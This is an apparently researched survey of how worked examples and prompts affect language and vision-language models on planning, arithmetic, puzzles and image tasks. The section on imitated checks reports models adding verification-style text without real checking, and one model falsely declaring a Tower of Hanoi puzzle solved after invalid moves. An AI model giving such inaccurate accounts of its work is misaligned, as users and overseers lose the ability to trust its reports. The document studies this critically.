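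Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024), in *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, criticised studies that count only perfect plans. They also measured whether a plan was executable, meaning that every move was legal, even if the plan did not reach the goal. Training models to write a chain of thought made more of their plans executable without directly increasing the share that were fully correct. Rewarding models for reproducing unbroken stretches of a correct plan improved both measures on longer problems, by 9% and 7%.

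These results come from fine-tuning on thousands of plans, so they do not show what a few examples in a prompt would do. Executability alone is also a weak measure, because a plan that repeatedly picks up and puts down the same block is executable. The number of correct moves before the first error would be a better measure of whether a model followed the procedure it was shown.

Stechly and colleagues looked for partial gains in one task, which required GPT-4-Turbo to join the last letters of a list of words. On long lists, worked examples no longer improved accuracy, but answers were closer to the correct string and used the right letters, though in the wrong order or number. The researchers see this as a change of style, but the model could equally have been carrying out a procedure imperfectly.

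For two of these simpler tasks, the study also tested examples with incorrect steps:

| Prompt (accuracy of GPT-4-Turbo, %) | Tracking coin flips | Joining last letters |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 56.4 | 10.0 |
| Step-by-step cue | 95.7 | 52.5 |
| Correct worked examples | 98.9 | 51.1 |
| Incorrect worked examples | 96.8 | 48.2 |

The cue alone gave nearly all the benefit, and incorrect steps lowered scores by only 2 to 3 points. The examples probably prompted the model to write out a method it already had. The coin-flip method also worked on longer sequences. Accuracy was perfect for one to four flips and first fell below 90% at 31 flips.

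### Adding long numbers

An earlier experiment had much more success extending a rule. In *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning*, Zhou, Nova and colleagues (2022) gave Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, three worked additions with answers of up to five digits, then tested it on sums with answers of up to 19 digits.

Their examples left the model very little to infer. To show why this was needed, they use the sum 182 + 376. An ordinary solution shows that 2 + 6 gives no carry and that 8 + 7 gives a carry of 1. A reader who already knows addition sees when to carry, but the same two steps also fit a rule that the second column always carries. The new prompt therefore included the calculation behind every carry. It also repeated the remaining digits at each step, so the model always worked on the last digit instead of counting along the number to find its place.

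| Task | Length tested | Accuracy with the detailed rule | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 19 | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Subtraction | 14 | 65.6% | 16.7% |
| Multiplication | 7 | 79.7% | 5.5% |
| Whether a list has an odd or even number of 1s | 20 | 95.0% | 50.0% (random guessing) |

For addition, the 9.5% came from examples that showed only questions and answers, so the 81-point difference comes from what the examples contained. If errors are equally likely at each digit, 90.5% accuracy on 19-digit answers means about 99.5% reliability per digit, against about 88% for the question-and-answer prompt. Accuracy also fell as the sums grew when the prompt gave instructions without worked additions, so stating the rule was not enough. Accuracy was extremely low when the examples set out the intermediate digits tersely, possibly because this format steered the model away from sums it had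 memorised but didn't make the procedure clear.

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether Codex was following the steps shown in the examples. When they put an error into every calculation step, accuracy fell to nearly zero, but errors in only a minority of steps did little harm. Whenever Codex's final answer was right, all its intermediate steps were right too. This is strong evidence that Codex took its procedure from the prompt, unlike the sentiment models that tolerated random labels. Still, the prompt may have made a familiar method reliable rather than taught Codex addition, since its training text surely described carrying many times.

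Several differences could explain why addition extended much better than block stacking. The addition prompt reduced every step to a small calculation in a fixed place, while planning a stack requires searching the goal for the next block. Zhou and colleagues also refined their prompt extensively, for example by changing the separator between digits from spaces to commas because Codex handled commas better.

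A detailed rule in a worked example can interfere with a model's work on the rest of the problem. When Zhou and colleagues put the addition procedure into worked examples of word problems, the model became much worse at setting up the solutions. They then had the model pass each sum to a second copy whose prompt contained the procedure. On 50 word problems with large numbers, this raised the accuracy of the sums from 61.9% to 98.4%, and overall accuracy from 27.4% to 55.8%. But the share of problems the model set up correctly still fell, from 70.6% to 57.7%.

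### Supplying the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi

In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks and 255 for eight. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on this puzzle. The prompt stated the rules and listed the moves for three disks, so it already contained one example that gave only the answer.

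The models began to fail at the Tower of Hanoi with seven or eight disks. When the prompt included the algorithm, accuracy still collapsed at about the same number of disks. The puzzle is so well known that the models might have already memorised the algorithm and gained nothing from seeing it. Shojaee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a less familiar puzzle about swapping red and blue checkers, and again the algorithm gave no meaningful improvement.

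*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argues that the original test did not separate reasoning from the ability to write out very long lists. In preliminary tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models wrote a short program to solve the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi with very high accuracy. These models could therefore produce the algorithm, even though listing all 32,767 moves would have been impractical.

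The objection about length is convincing only for the largest puzzles. The limit for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and R1 was 64,000 tokens. If each move takes about ten tokens, a full solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000, and the prompt also told models to write complete lists while thinking. But a solution for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Shojaee and colleagues point out that the first error there typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves.

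Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably became less reliable on each move as the puzzle grew. If it had averaged one error every 40 moves at all puzzle sizes, it would have solved fewer than half of the five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, but it solved nearly all of them. A stated algorithm gives less guidance than Zhou's worked additions did. A closer equivalent would be a complete worked solution that lists the contents of all three pegs after every move.

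### What later models do

Stechly's results cover models from 2023 and 2024, and the Tower of Hanoi results cover models from early 2025, so neither shows the limits of current models. Even within that period, performance on block problems changed greatly. Shojaee and colleagues also tested R1 on a version of Blocksworld that asks for the fewest moves. With its usual random sampling, R1's accuracy did not collapse until the problems had 30 blocks. When R1 always chose the most likely next token, accuracy collapsed at four blocks, so the choice of decoding setting alone could have led to a very different conclusion about the model.

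More recent experiments use worked examples for longer and less tidy tasks. In *Transferring the Intelligence of VLMs to Robotic Control* (Guo, Mo and colleagues, 2026), vision-language models controlled simulated two-armed robots through short text commands. The prompt could include one recorded run of the same task in a tidy scene, with images, commands, their measured effects and a short reason for each round of moves. The models were then tested in randomised scenes. One such example raised GPT-6 Astra's success rate over 50 tasks from 53.2% to 73.6%.

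This example extended to new surroundings, but not to a longer version of the task. It combined several kinds of information, so the result does not show how much the written reasons contributed. Adding more examples after the first made little difference. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded in 47.0% of runs with no examples, 62.2% with one, 65.4% with four and 62.7% with eight. Each rate is based on 500 runs, and the differences between one, four and eight examples are small enough to be chance.

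### Rules for a puzzle in an image

SPaRC is a set of puzzles based on the video game *The Witness*. The solver draws a line through a grid from a start point to an exit, and symbols in the grid restrict the route. For instance, the line must separate squares of different colours into different regions. *Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a default prompt that states the rules briefly and an expanded prompt for the same images. The expanded prompt defines the cells that the line may use and the "rule cells" (those with two odd coordinates) that it must go around. It also shows how particular lines enclose particular regions.

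Both prompts forbid the line from entering a rule cell. The expanded prompt adds the instruction "Double check that the path doesn't go through any rule cells", with a note that crossing one is "the most common beginner mistake".

One worked region in the expanded prompt is wrong. The line it describes is supposed to enclose the cells (1,1), (1,3) and (3,3), but it encloses (1,1), (1,3) and (3,1). Zhou's results suggest that a single error among many correct steps may do little harm, but a model that follows this example closely could learn the wrong idea of a region. Anyone who writes rules into examples should check them as carefully as the answer key.

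Stating a rule did not ensure that models obeyed it. Averaged over seven models, 32% to 40% of the lines drawn from images entered a rule cell. Once a model has written its route, it can easily check for this by looking for a pair of odd coordinates.

A larger problem was that models misread the board. Explaining regions cannot help much if the model starts its line in the wrong place. With the original images, only 11.8% of routes connected the correct start and exit, and printing coordinates in the cells raised this to about 90%.

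### Checks that are only imitated

A check can raise accuracy only if it catches errors and the model then repairs them. Let p be the share of answers that are right before the check, d the share of wrong answers that it catches, r the share of those that the model repairs, and f the share of right answers that the model spoils after doubting them. Then

accuracy after the check = p(1 − f) + (1 − p) · d · r

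If p is 0.70, d is 0.5, r is 0.6 and f is 0.02, accuracy rises from 70% to 77.6%. A model that always writes "this matches the goal" has d = 0 and f = 0, so its accuracy stays at 70% even if its output looks careful.

Worked examples can easily encourage this kind of imitation. Their answers are normally correct, so every check they show succeeds. A model could match such examples about equally well by carrying out checks or by simply ending with a reassuring sentence. An example in which the check fails and leads to a correction would distinguish the two. Huang and colleagues used this idea in training by inserting wrong moves into plans, marking them as wrong and following them with the correct move. Even examples with real self-correction may not be enough, since other models did not appear to pick up that habit from R1's solutions.

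*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an extreme example of an empty closing statement. Qwen3-4B, running without its reasoning mode, made an illegal move at step 23 of a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi and continued with invalid moves. At step 63 it wrote that all the disks were on the target peg, although the puzzle takes at least 127 moves to solve.

Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, measured the form of a check separately from its substance. The models, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, received instructions rather than worked examples. The instructions had seven steps: state the claim, predict a result, work step by step, audit the data, verify key results by another method, state the limits of the conclusion and list untested predictions. In three of the tasks, the models had to evaluate a flawed report, such as a claim of high user satisfaction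 based on a survey answered mostly by an app's most active users.

Two AI raters looked for a section on limits or predictions, which counted as the visible format, and for a diagnostic check that the model had actually carried out. The results for the four larger models were:

| Instruction | Visible format | Check carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary task prompt | 0 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Seven-step protocol | 60 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
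| Protocol plus steps for missing information | 60 of 60 | 5 of 60 |
| Instruction to say whether the information is sufficient | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |

The protocol changed how every response looked, but there was no sign that the model did more checking. The only check that counted under the protocol was poor, because the model slightly miscalculated the margin of error for the average satisfaction score and did not address the overrepresentation of active users.

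However, these counts probably make the responses look worse than they were. One model evaluated a report that studied only successful startups. It noticed that some of these startups lacked the supposedly essential features and said the report should have included failed ones. This was a good criticism, but it did not count as a diagnostic check. The raters also found the category hard to apply. One originally assigned it to six of the 60 protocol responses, and the other assigned it to one. The study used only three tasks and one family of models from 2024, so it cannot rule out a modest benefit from the protocol.

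A more direct test would be to give a model draft solutions with planted errors and count how often its checking step finds them. The test would also need drafts without errors, because a model that called every draft wrong would otherwise get a perfect score.

### When the evaluator does the checking

Some evaluations tell the model when its answer is wrong. *EYE-Q* (Najar, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models on 1,343 picture puzzles that hint at a word or phrase. For example, a cup of tea on a chair stands for "teacher". In the basic condition, the model gets the picture and the number of letters in the answer.

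The "iterative refinement" condition starts the same way. If the answer is wrong, the evaluator shows the model its previous guess, tells it the guess is incorrect and adds, "Analyze the image carefully and try again." The model gets up to three attempts, and the puzzle counts as solved if any of them is right. This raised average accuracy across six models and four groups of puzzles from 11.53% to 15.63%, while three solved examples in the prompt raised it to 13.7%.

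In this condition, the answer key flags every wrong answer and no right ones, so d is 1 and f is 0 in the formula. The gain of 4.1 points means the models corrected about 4.6% of their wrong first answers. This measures how well they correct an answer once they know it is wrong. It provides no evidence that they could have noticed the mistake themselves.

Part of the gain may also come from having more attempts. The models used their default sampling settings, so their answers could vary between runs. GPT-5.2's score on the Arabic puzzles fell from 6.38% to 4.26% under refinement, a difference of one puzzle. Refinement never discards a correct answer, so the two conditions must have started from different first answers. Three independent attempts without feedback, scored in the same way, would show how much the feedback adds.

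To measure how well a model checks its own answers, an evaluator would have to ask for a review after every answer, right or wrong, and score only the final answer. The model could then lose points by abandoning correct answers, which could also happen when a user who does not know the solution asks for a review.

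## Whether vision-language models use the images in the examples

An example with an image gives a vision-language model (VLM) much more to process than an example in words. Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) turned each image into 64 tokens, and LLaVA v1.5, a later open model, uses 576, while an answer such as "3" usually takes one. To learn from the images, a model also has to connect each answer to the right image and to whatever in that image makes the answer correct. It can skip this by relying on the text alone, for instance by copying the most common answer or imitating the answers' style. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about whether current VLMs learn from the images themselves.

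### Testing whether the pictures matter

Take the two-shot prompt with photographs of cups to count. An evaluator can change its examples and run the test again:

| Change to the examples | What a drop in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|
| Replace each picture with a black one | The model used what the pictures show |
| Remove the pictures | The model used the pictures, or needed the usual layout |
| Swap the pictures between examples | The model used the match between picture and answer |
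| Shuffle the answers between examples | The model used the match between the answer and the rest of the example |

If every example asks "How many cups?", swapping the pictures between examples mismatches pictures and answers in the same way as swapping the answers. If the questions differ, swapping the answers also mismatches them with their questions, so swapping the pictures is the better test of whether the model uses the images.

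Unchanged accuracy is harder to interpret. A model that can already count may need only the text of the examples on a counting task, yet make good use of the pictures on a task that requires them.

*Advancing Multimodal In-Context Learning in Large Vision-Language Models with Task-Aware Demonstrations* (Li, 2025) changed the text of the examples instead. One version gave every example the same question or the same answer, so a model could still recognise the kind of task but could not learn how answers depend on pictures. Another version hid the task by inserting wording from image captioning, such as "describe the whole image". Li tested two models with 7 and 9 billion parameters and concluded that recognising the task mattered more than learning from the examples. This resembles what Min and colleagues found for text, but Li kept the pictures in every version, so the test gives little evidence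 about their contribution.

### Flamingo's "zero-shot" scores

Flamingo could take up to 32 examples with images or videos in one prompt. Each piece of text could draw directly only on the image just before it, which helped the model match answers to images. Information from earlier images had to reach the test question through the text in between.

Alayrac and colleagues also reported "zero-shot" scores, but the prompts for these contained two examples from the task with their images removed. On a question-answering benchmark, for instance, the prompt would contain two questions with their answers, then the test image and its question.

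Flamingo's prompt included two text-only examples, probably to show the answer format. The model was a base model that had learned about images from web pages and captions. Without examples, it might have answered a question with a long description when the benchmark expected one word. The two examples could prevent this without demonstrating how to answer from a picture.

The table shows scores for the largest Flamingo model. The COCO score measures how closely the model's captions match the wording of human-written ones, and can exceed 100. On HatefulMemes, guessing would score 50.

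| Benchmark | Two examples without images | Four with images | 32 with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2: questions about photographs | 56.3 | 63.1 | 67.6 |
| VizWiz: questions from blind users | 31.6 | 39.6 | 49.8 |
| COCO: captions | 84.3 | 103.2 | 113.8 |
| HatefulMemes: detecting hateful memes | 46.4 | 68.6 | 70.0 |

The paper labels the first column "0" and compares it with other systems' zero-shot results. The best earlier zero-shot score on COCO was 32.2. Some of Flamingo's lead may come from the two captions in its prompt, since captions in COCO's plain, one-sentence style score higher.

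The label also affects estimates of how much Flamingo gained from examples. The 6.8-point rise on VQAv2 is the difference between its scores with two text-only examples and with four complete ones. If the text-only examples already helped with the format, the full effect of the examples was larger. On HatefulMemes, the full effect may have been smaller than the measured difference, because the model scored below chance with the text-only examples and might have done better with none.

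These figures also don't isolate the effect of the images, because the number of examples changed too. To isolate it, Alayrac and colleagues would have needed to compare two text-only examples with the same two examples plus their images.

### Captions for blacked-out pictures

*What do vision-language models see in the context?* (Dos Santos, Colombini and Avila, 2025) later made this kind of comparison, testing seven models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on three captioning benchmarks. For each test picture, a program found similar pictures in COCO's training set and added them to the prompt with their captions.

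Replacing the example pictures with black ones made little difference to most models, and both versions of InstructBLIP even improved on two of the benchmarks. When the pictures were removed and only the captions remained, three models did better and OpenFlamingo, an open imitation of Flamingo, hardly changed. The base version of Idefics2 and one version of InstructBLIP did much worse, especially with few examples. The researchers suggest that captions without pictures hurt Idefics2's performance because its training data alternated between the two. They conclude that the models do not "see" the example images and rely mainly on the text.

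However, the retrieval program had already selected examples similar to the test picture. If the test picture shows a surfer, most of the retrieved captions will probably describe surfers too. A model can then write a good caption by combining these captions with information from the test picture, and the example pictures add almost nothing. Randomly chosen examples would remove this shortcut. The results show that the example pictures were largely unnecessary in this test, but not that the models were unable to use them.

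Dos Santos and colleagues also measured how much attention the models gave to each part of the prompt. LLaVA-Next-Interleave, a model trained on sequences of images and text, gave very little attention to the example pictures and more to the captions. InstructBLIP did the reverse, yet its scores rose on two benchmarks when the pictures were black, so heavy attention to a picture does not mean that the model benefits from the picture's content. The attention patterns were much the same for real and black pictures.

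LLaVA v1.5's score dropped to zero with eight or more examples. The researchers attribute this to the model's training on single image-text pairs, but a simpler explanation is that the prompt doesn't fit in its context window of 4,096 tokens. Eight example images and the test image alone take 9 × 576 = 5,184 tokens.

### Base and instruction-tuned models

The captioning study tested only one model, Idefics2, both before and after instruction tuning. Without examples, the tuned version scored much higher than the base version, but with examples it scored about 20 points lower. *FewMMBench* tests 26 open models from six families, none larger than 9 billion parameters, on nine multiple-choice tasks such as counting objects and recognising actions. Three of the models are base models, and the table compares them with their instruction-tuned versions.

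| Model | Version | No examples | Four random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Base | 18.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Tuned | 65.5% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Base | 36.2% | 79.1% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Tuned | 76.0% | 80.2% |
| xGen-MM | Base | 15.8% | 38.4% |
| xGen-MM | Tuned | 70.0% | 68.8% |

The questions have two to four options, so random guessing would score at least 25%. Two of the base models scored less than that without examples, which suggests that many of their replies had no answer the scorer could read. Much of their gain from the examples probably came from learning the answer format. With four examples, the base version of Qwen2-VL-7B came within about a point of the tuned version, so it evidently already had most of the visual ability it needed.

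Four random examples raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points across the 23 tuned models. The examples clearly affected many of these models, but the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Eleven models gained accuracy, eleven lost it and one stayed the same, with changes ranging from a loss of 6.7 points to a gain of 7.3. Choosing examples that resembled the test question brought no consistent benefit either.

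With four examples, adding worked reasoning lowered accuracy in 16 models and raised it in ten, compared with similar examples without reasoning, for an average loss of 0.4 points. These results, from the paper's own table, do not support its claim that worked reasoning lowered performance in every model. The large losses came when the number of worked examples rose from four to eight, which lowered accuracy in 25 of the 26 models, by 5.2 points on average and by 24 points in InternVL2.5-4B. Without the reasoning, extra examples did not consistently raise accuracy and sometimes lowered it, so prompt length may be part of the problem.

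Errors in the reasoning may also be part of the explanation. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the steps, and three volunteers checked 450 of them, judging the final answer correct in 82.2%. The model may therefore have learned something wrong from roughly one example in six, although the researchers take the result as a sign of good quality.

### Copying and short answers

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Mimicking or Reasoning*, asked whether models learn a method from the examples or only imitate their surface features. They first tested two older models, OpenFlamingo and Idefics2, with examples of the same type of task from a different dataset. A model that had learned a method should still benefit. OpenFlamingo improved steadily with examples from the same dataset, but gained little or nothing from the other dataset's examples. They also found cases where a model copied an answer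 from the examples.

The scorer accepted only exact matches, so a correct two-word answer could count as wrong if the answer key had only one word. Examples from the same dataset show the model how long its answers should be, which would explain much of the difference.

The researchers then tested newer models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. They compared the zero-shot score with the best score from one, two, four and eight examples, which favours the examples. Even so, on three benchmarks that require reasoning about pictures, the best score with examples was higher in only 15 of 42 comparisons, and never by more than 3.3 points.

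The results for Llama-3.2-11B again suggest that examples help by showing the expected answer format. Examples raised its accuracy from 53.9% to 74.6% on TextVQA and from 20.1% to 44.0% on OK-VQA, which both expect short answers and score them by matching words. On the three reasoning benchmarks, where another language model judged the answers, its largest gain was 1.3 points.

Examples without reasoning could sharply lower the accuracy of models that normally write out their reasoning. On one benchmark, LLaVA-CoT's accuracy fell from 56.3% without examples to 42.3% with eight such examples. When the examples included reasoning in the model's own format, its accuracy was 51.0%. Examples without reasoning had a similar effect on models solving mathematics problems in text.

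Correcting the reasoning in the examples, or dropping examples with wrong answers, made little consistent difference. Huang and colleagues conclude that current VLMs do not use examples effectively. But some of these models already scored above 90% without examples, so better reasoning in the prompt could not have raised their scores much even if they could learn from it.

### A large gain on mimed actions

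Examples made a much bigger difference in Cho, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* The benchmark contains 86 animated performances of mimed actions, such as shooting a basketball without a ball. Each comes in ten variants with different characters, backgrounds or camera angles, making 860 clips. People identify almost all of them. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini three solved examples of a football shot, fishing and violin playing. The table gives its scores on the 86 clips of the basic variant.

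| GPT-4o mini | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing from four options | 41.9% | 74.4% |
| Naming the action freely | 11.6% | 9.3% |

The three clips used as examples may have been among the test clips in the few-shot evaluation. Cho and colleagues say the few-shot scores exclude them, but a score of 74.4% corresponds to 64 of 86 clips, and no whole number out of 83 gives that percentage. Including them could explain only a small part of the gain, since removing three correct answers would leave 61 of 83, or 73.5%. Some test clips may also repeat an action from the examples, as the 86 clips show only 47 different actions.

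A gain of 28 clips is too large to be due to chance. The examples more likely helped GPT-4o mini choose among the options than taught it to recognise mimed movements, because it did slightly worse with examples when it had to name the movements without options. Gemini 1.5 Flash showed a weaker version of the same pattern, rising from 52.3% to 57.0% with options and falling from 19.8% to 14.0% without them. Repeating the test with blacked-out example clips would show whether GPT-4o mini needed to see the clips.

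### When examples make no difference

If examples do not change a model's score, the model may already have been able to do the task, or it may have failed to use the examples. An evaluator can tell these apart with a task whose rule appears only in the examples. A separate prompt that states the rule shows whether the model can apply it. If it can, but scores no better than guessing when it has to find the rule in the examples, it has failed to learn from them. A test of whether the model uses the pictures also needs example answers that do not reveal the rule on their own.

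*Why Multimodal In-Context Learning Lags Behind?* (Wang and Li, 2026) reports an experiment close to this design. Four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters had to find the odd one out in a group of coloured shapes, where one item differed in colour and another in shape. The examples showed which difference counted. The models received the same problems as pictures and as text. Without examples, they scored between 39% and 50% in both forms. With four examples, accuracy rose to between 80% and 91% with text, but only to between 64% and 79% with pictures.

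These models used the examples, but they may not have used the pictures in them. An example answer such as "gray" is enough to reveal that the task is about colour. The researchers tried to show that the pictures mattered by spreading the models' attention evenly over all image tokens. Three models fell back to between 45% and 52%, and the fourth fell to 0%. If this change also affected the test picture, the drop shows only that the models needed to see that picture.

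Wang and Li argue that the models infer the rule from the examples but fail to apply it to the test picture. When they adjusted the models' attention to correct this, accuracy on the task rose by at most 1.1 points. This gives their explanation little support, because accuracy was 4 to 25 points lower with pictures than with text.

*TwinICL* (Xue, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models can use example pictures. Each problem shows a row of shapes, either drawn or named in words, and the model has to apply a hidden rule, such as giving the second shape. With 16 examples, six open models averaged 12 to 29 points lower across 38 tasks with pictures than with words.

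In five of the tasks, the answer was the shape at a fixed position in a row of five. A model can't work out the position from an example answer such as "heart" without also using the picture, so a model that ignored the example pictures would average about 20% on these tasks. The other two tasks asked for the most common shape. Even with perfect scores on those, such a model would average at most about 43% over all seven tasks. Three of the six models scored higher, at 47.8%, 51.6% and 60.1%, so they must have used the example pictures at least some of the time.

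The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-35B on five tasks with the models' reasoning modes switched off. The table gives average accuracy.

| Prompt | GPT-5.4, words | GPT-5.4, pictures | Qwen, words | Qwen, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, no examples | 100% | 81.0% | 97.6% | 45.4% |
| Rule and 16 examples without answers | 100% | 65.8% | 97.0% | 54.6% |
| Rule and 16 complete examples | 100% | 93.2% | 97.8% | 70.4% |
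| 16 complete examples, no rule | 67.8% | 59.4% | 64.8% | 38.2% |

Both models did worse with pictures than with words even when the prompt stated the rule and contained no examples, so much of that gap does not come from how they learn from examples. For GPT-5.4, adding 16 pictures without answers lowered accuracy by 15 points, but adding the answers too raised it above its level without examples. Complete examples helped both models even though the prompt already stated the rule, perhaps by showing how to read the drawings.

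The task of giving the second shape separates the two explanations most clearly. With pictures, GPT-5.4 scored 90% when the prompt stated the rule, but 20%, the same as guessing, when the prompt gave 16 examples and no rule. So it could do the task but did not learn it from the examples. It scored only 27% when the same examples were in words, so the pictures were not the main obstacle.

This failure was also easy to correct. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to infer the rule that the examples shared and turned on its reasoning mode, its average over the picture versions of the five tasks rose from 59.4% to 99.0%. The same changes raised Qwen's average from 38.2% to only 61.8%. Adding a caption that named the shapes in each picture raised it to 97.0%, so Qwen's main remaining difficulty was reading the pictures, as with the models that misread the boards in the grid puzzles.

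## Examples that correct answers driven by expectation

A vision-language model that is shown an image of a three-legged peacock and says it has two legs may be unable to count the legs, or it may be able to count them but give the number peacocks normally have.

Expectation plays a part in such errors. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, showed five leading models pictures of animals with an extra leg. Accuracy averaged 2.1%, and 94% of the wrong answers gave the animal's usual number of legs. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on a wider range of subjects, such as cars with six wheels. The models averaged 91.6% on ordinary pictures and 49.5% on altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. But a model might give the usual number because it can't count what is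 in the picture.

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, researchers at Princeton University used demonstrations to distinguish between the two possibilities. Suppose the prompt first shows a five-legged dog and a two-legged parrot, each with the right answer. These examples show that the question is about the legs in the picture, but give no information about the peacock. If the model now answers "three", it could probably count the legs all along.

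### Ordinary and altered pictures

The main test has 650 ordinary and 510 altered pictures in five tasks:

| Task | Ordinary | Altered | Example of an altered picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count an animal's legs | 90 | 110 | A three-legged peacock |
| Name an animal's colour | 120 | 120 | A pink raven |
| Name a traffic sign's shape | 120 | 120 | A diamond-shaped stop sign |
| Say which way an object faces | 160 | 80 | An object facing up or down |
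| Say where one object is relative to another | 160 | 80 | Two objects in an unusual arrangement |

A model can correctly answer questions about the ordinary pictures either from the image or from expectation, but for the altered ones it has to use the image. Google's Gemini generated or redrew the pictures in both groups, so they should look equally artificial. Two of the researchers labelled every picture without knowing the intended answer, and the team kept a picture only if both chose that answer and found the picture clear. Of 936 altered candidates, 426 failed this check.

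A "simple" control tests the same skills on plain shapes, for example by asking how many circles there are. Expectation can't help or hurt on these questions, so a low score points to a missing skill or a misunderstood task. Another control also replaces the shape's name with a phrase such as "the target shape", so the model has to work out from the examples which shape is meant. Low zero-shot scores on this control partly reflect the unclear wording.

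The prompts contained 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 examples. For each number above zero, the researchers drew ten sets and used the same ten for every test picture in a task. They balanced each set across the possible answers and, where they could, across ordinary and altered pictures.

### Gains on altered pictures

With 16 examples, Qwen3-VL 235B gained 27.2 points on altered pictures and 2.9 on ordinary ones. The 32-billion-parameter version gained 15.1 points on altered pictures, from about 61% to 76%, and lost 1.6 on ordinary ones. The paper breaks the changes down by task:

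| Change with 16 examples (points) | 32B, ordinary | 32B, altered | 235B, ordinary | 235B, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | −7.0 | +32.6 | −6.3 | +29.4 |
| Colour | −3.8 | +15.3 | +2.3 | +18.9 |
| Shape | 0.0 | +12.3 | +0.2 | +15.6 |
| Direction | −0.5 | +21.0 | +3.0 | +39.8 |
| Relative position | −0.2 | +5.2 | +2.9 | +12.3 |

Some of these figures conflict with others in the paper. The 235B model's gains on altered pictures average 22.6 points when weighted by the number of pictures, not 27.2. For colour, the appendix reports that the 32B model rose from 70.0% to 96.7% on altered pictures, a gain of 26.7 points rather than 15.3. Whichever figures are right, the gains are larger on altered pictures in every row.

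The researchers also report overall gains of 9.7 to 30.3 points for five families of models with about 30 billion parameters. Their own results for the separate tasks do not support all of these totals:

| Model | Reported overall gain | Gain implied by the task results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 32B | +9.7 | +10.0 |
| Gemma-4 31B | +11.5 | +11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | +15.5 | +2.3 |
| InternVL3.5 38B | +18.3 | +3.2 |
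| Qwen3.5 27B | +30.3 | +19.6 |

InternVL's largest gain on any task was 6.2 points, so it cannot have gained 18.3 points overall. On leg counting, InternVL and Qwen2.5-VL each improved by a point or less. Either they can't count the legs in these pictures or they failed to use the examples.

Even the gain for Qwen3.5 has more than one cause. Nearly half of it comes from the direction task. On the simple version of that task, where there is no expectation to overcome, the model's score rose from 15.0% without examples to 99.9% with 16. Guessing would score about 17%, so the examples must have corrected some other problem, such as a misunderstanding of the question or unreadable answers.

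The best support from outside the Qwen family comes from Gemma-4 31B. Its accuracy rose from about 67% to 86% on altered pictures and stayed near 88% on ordinary ones.

Small models gained little from the examples, and some got worse. Qwen3-VL 4B improved by 0.1 to 7.2 points, depending on the task, while Qwen3.5 4B fell from 64.2% to 22.3% on the direction task. Small models may barely use the answers in the examples. When the researchers shuffled the answers in 32 examples of the simple tasks, the 235B model scored 57.5%, down from 81.1% zero-shot, but the 2B model stayed within half a point of its zero-shot score.

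### Blocking parts of the picture

To see what had changed inside the models, the researchers looked for words that matched each image token's internal representation. In the peacock picture, some tokens matched "peacock" and others matched "leg". With 16 examples, the models gave less attention to tokens for the animal's identity and more to tokens for the feature in question.

This happened in all four models they examined, even Qwen3-VL 4B, which gained only 6 points on leg counting. The shift can't show that the animal's identity caused the errors.

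In a more direct test, the researchers prevented the model from attending to the identity tokens while it produced its answer. As a control, they blocked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens from the rest of the picture. In a separate test with 16 examples, they blocked the tokens for the legs, colour or shape. The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL 32B on ordinary and altered pictures combined.

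| Prompt | Legs | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1% | 80.3% | 86.4% |
| No examples, random tokens blocked | 28.2% | 83.8% | 79.2% |
| No examples, identity tokens blocked | 46.3% | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| 16 examples | 54.4% | 92.2% | 94.5% |
| 16 examples, tokens for the feature blocked | 24.3% | 68.2% | 73.8% |

Blocking the identity tokens lowered leg-counting accuracy on ordinary pictures from 68.2% to 63.5%. Given the overall scores, accuracy on altered pictures must have risen from about 3% to 32%. The block adds nothing to the prompt, so the rise is strong evidence that the model could already count the legs in some altered pictures.

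Alzahrani and colleagues blurred everything in the pictures except the parts to be counted, which made the subject harder to recognise. Accuracy on altered pictures rose by an average of 4.3 points.

### From a gain to an ability

The Princeton researchers conclude that many of these errors come from expectations overriding an ability the models already have. Their argument has five steps:

1. If the examples taught only the answer format, they would help about equally on ordinary and altered pictures.
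2. The gain comes almost entirely from altered pictures.
3. So the examples changed how the model arrived at its answers.
4. A few examples do not give a model a visual ability it lacks.
5. So the ability was already there, and the model was not using it.

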